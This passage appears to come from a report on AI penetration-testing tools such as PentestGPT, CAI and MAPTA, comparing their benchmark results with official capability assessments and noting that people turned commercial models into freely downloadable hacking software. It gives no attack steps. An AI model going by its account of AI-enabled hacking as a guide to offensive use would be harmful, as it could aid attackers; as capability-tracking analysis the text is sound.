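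PentestGPT was the best-known tool, but its developers published no major new benchmark result between the 2024 version of their paper and the tool's version 1.0 in December 2025. By then, models had gone from solving some student exercises to completing a few expert-level ones. CAI and MAPTA provided some of the results missing from this period, but they used different tests, so nobody could calculate a rate of progress from the three tools' results.

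On balance, the tools showed early that AI could do more than the first official assessment suggested, but they were late to show that progress was speeding up. They were better at warning that people would turn commercial models into free hacking software for anyone to download, which the official tests didn't measure. That practice was already visible in April 2023, more than three years before attackers adopted ARTEX.
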